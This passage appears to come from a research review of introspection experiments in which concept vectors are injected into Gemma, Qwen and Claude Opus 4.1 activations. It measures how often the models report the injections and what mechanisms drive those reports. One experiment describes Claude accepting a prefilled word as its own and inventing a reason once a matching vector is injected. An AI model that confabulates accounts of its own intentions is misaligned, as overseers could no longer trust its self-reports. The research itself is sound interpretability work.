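Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Late "gate" features normally promote the answer "No". An injected vector activates many earlier features, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. Returning the gates to their unsteered values in a steered run cut reports from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their steered values into an unsteered run raised reports to at most 25.1%. Both the disrupting and the restoring patch suggest that the gates help cause the reports, but neither accounts for the whole effect.

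A correct report also doesn't show that the model has identified the content of the injected state. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the answer began, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, and that steering during the answer then pushes it towards the right word.

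### Whether the state is foreign or only out of place

An injected "bread" vector could stand out because no natural run produces such an activation, or because the conversation has nothing to do with bread. Another of Lindsey's experiments helps separate these explanations. He showed a model an unrelated sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the answer, "bread", himself. When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the answer, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have a similar effect.

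In the first condition, nobody altered the model's activations, and the model disowned the word because it did not fit the preceding text. In the second, an artificial state made the word fit, and the model accepted both the word and the state. At least for this question, the model's verdict depends on whether the state matches the text, not on where the state came from.

Work on unsteered models supports this reading. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models settle on a topic before they write the first word of an open-ended answer. When the researchers started the answer on a different topic, the models became less certain about what came next. The models could also report that someone else had written part of their answer. Swapping in cached states from real runs could produce or prevent this report, depending on whether the states matched the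 text.

Experiments with random vectors also give some evidence against a general detector of foreign states. Random vectors presumably resemble natural activations less than concept vectors do, so such a detector should respond to them at least as strongly. But Lindsey had to make them about four times as strong as his usual concept vectors before Claude reported any, and then it reported only 9 of 100. In all six models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested, random vectors of the same relative size led to fewer reports than concept vectors did, and in Gemma they led to none. However, later layers may hardly respond to most random directions, which would leave the model little to detect.

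Some results suggest that models are sensitive to unusual activations as such. Reversed concept vectors have no obvious meaning that could clash with the conversation, but at a suitable strength Claude reported them about as often as ordinary ones. Macar and colleagues found pairs of opposite vectors that both led to reports, and the gates they describe respond to the size of a disturbance in either direction. Models may also use different mechanisms to answer the two kinds of question. In Claude Opus 4.1, injections most affected answers to "did you mean to say that?" when made slightly past the middle of the network, and most affected reports of injected thoughts when made about two thirds of the way through.

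A model's report of an injection shows that the altered run contains a reaction that would be absent if the state had arisen in its usual context, but not that the state itself differs from a natural one. A better test would insert a complete activation from a natural run where it does not belong and compare the rate of such reports with the rate for an artificial vector of similar effect.

A missing report is even less informative. Claude Opus 4.1 failed to identify about 80% of the injected concepts, and Gemma's reports depended heavily on what else it was processing. Gemma reported 44.7% of injections when the image was plain grey, but only 15.3% when it showed an unrelated object. At twice the usual injection strength, Gemma said in 51% of trials that it *saw* the concept. In those trials it treated the implanted state as ordinary input, although nothing in the image could have caused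 that state.
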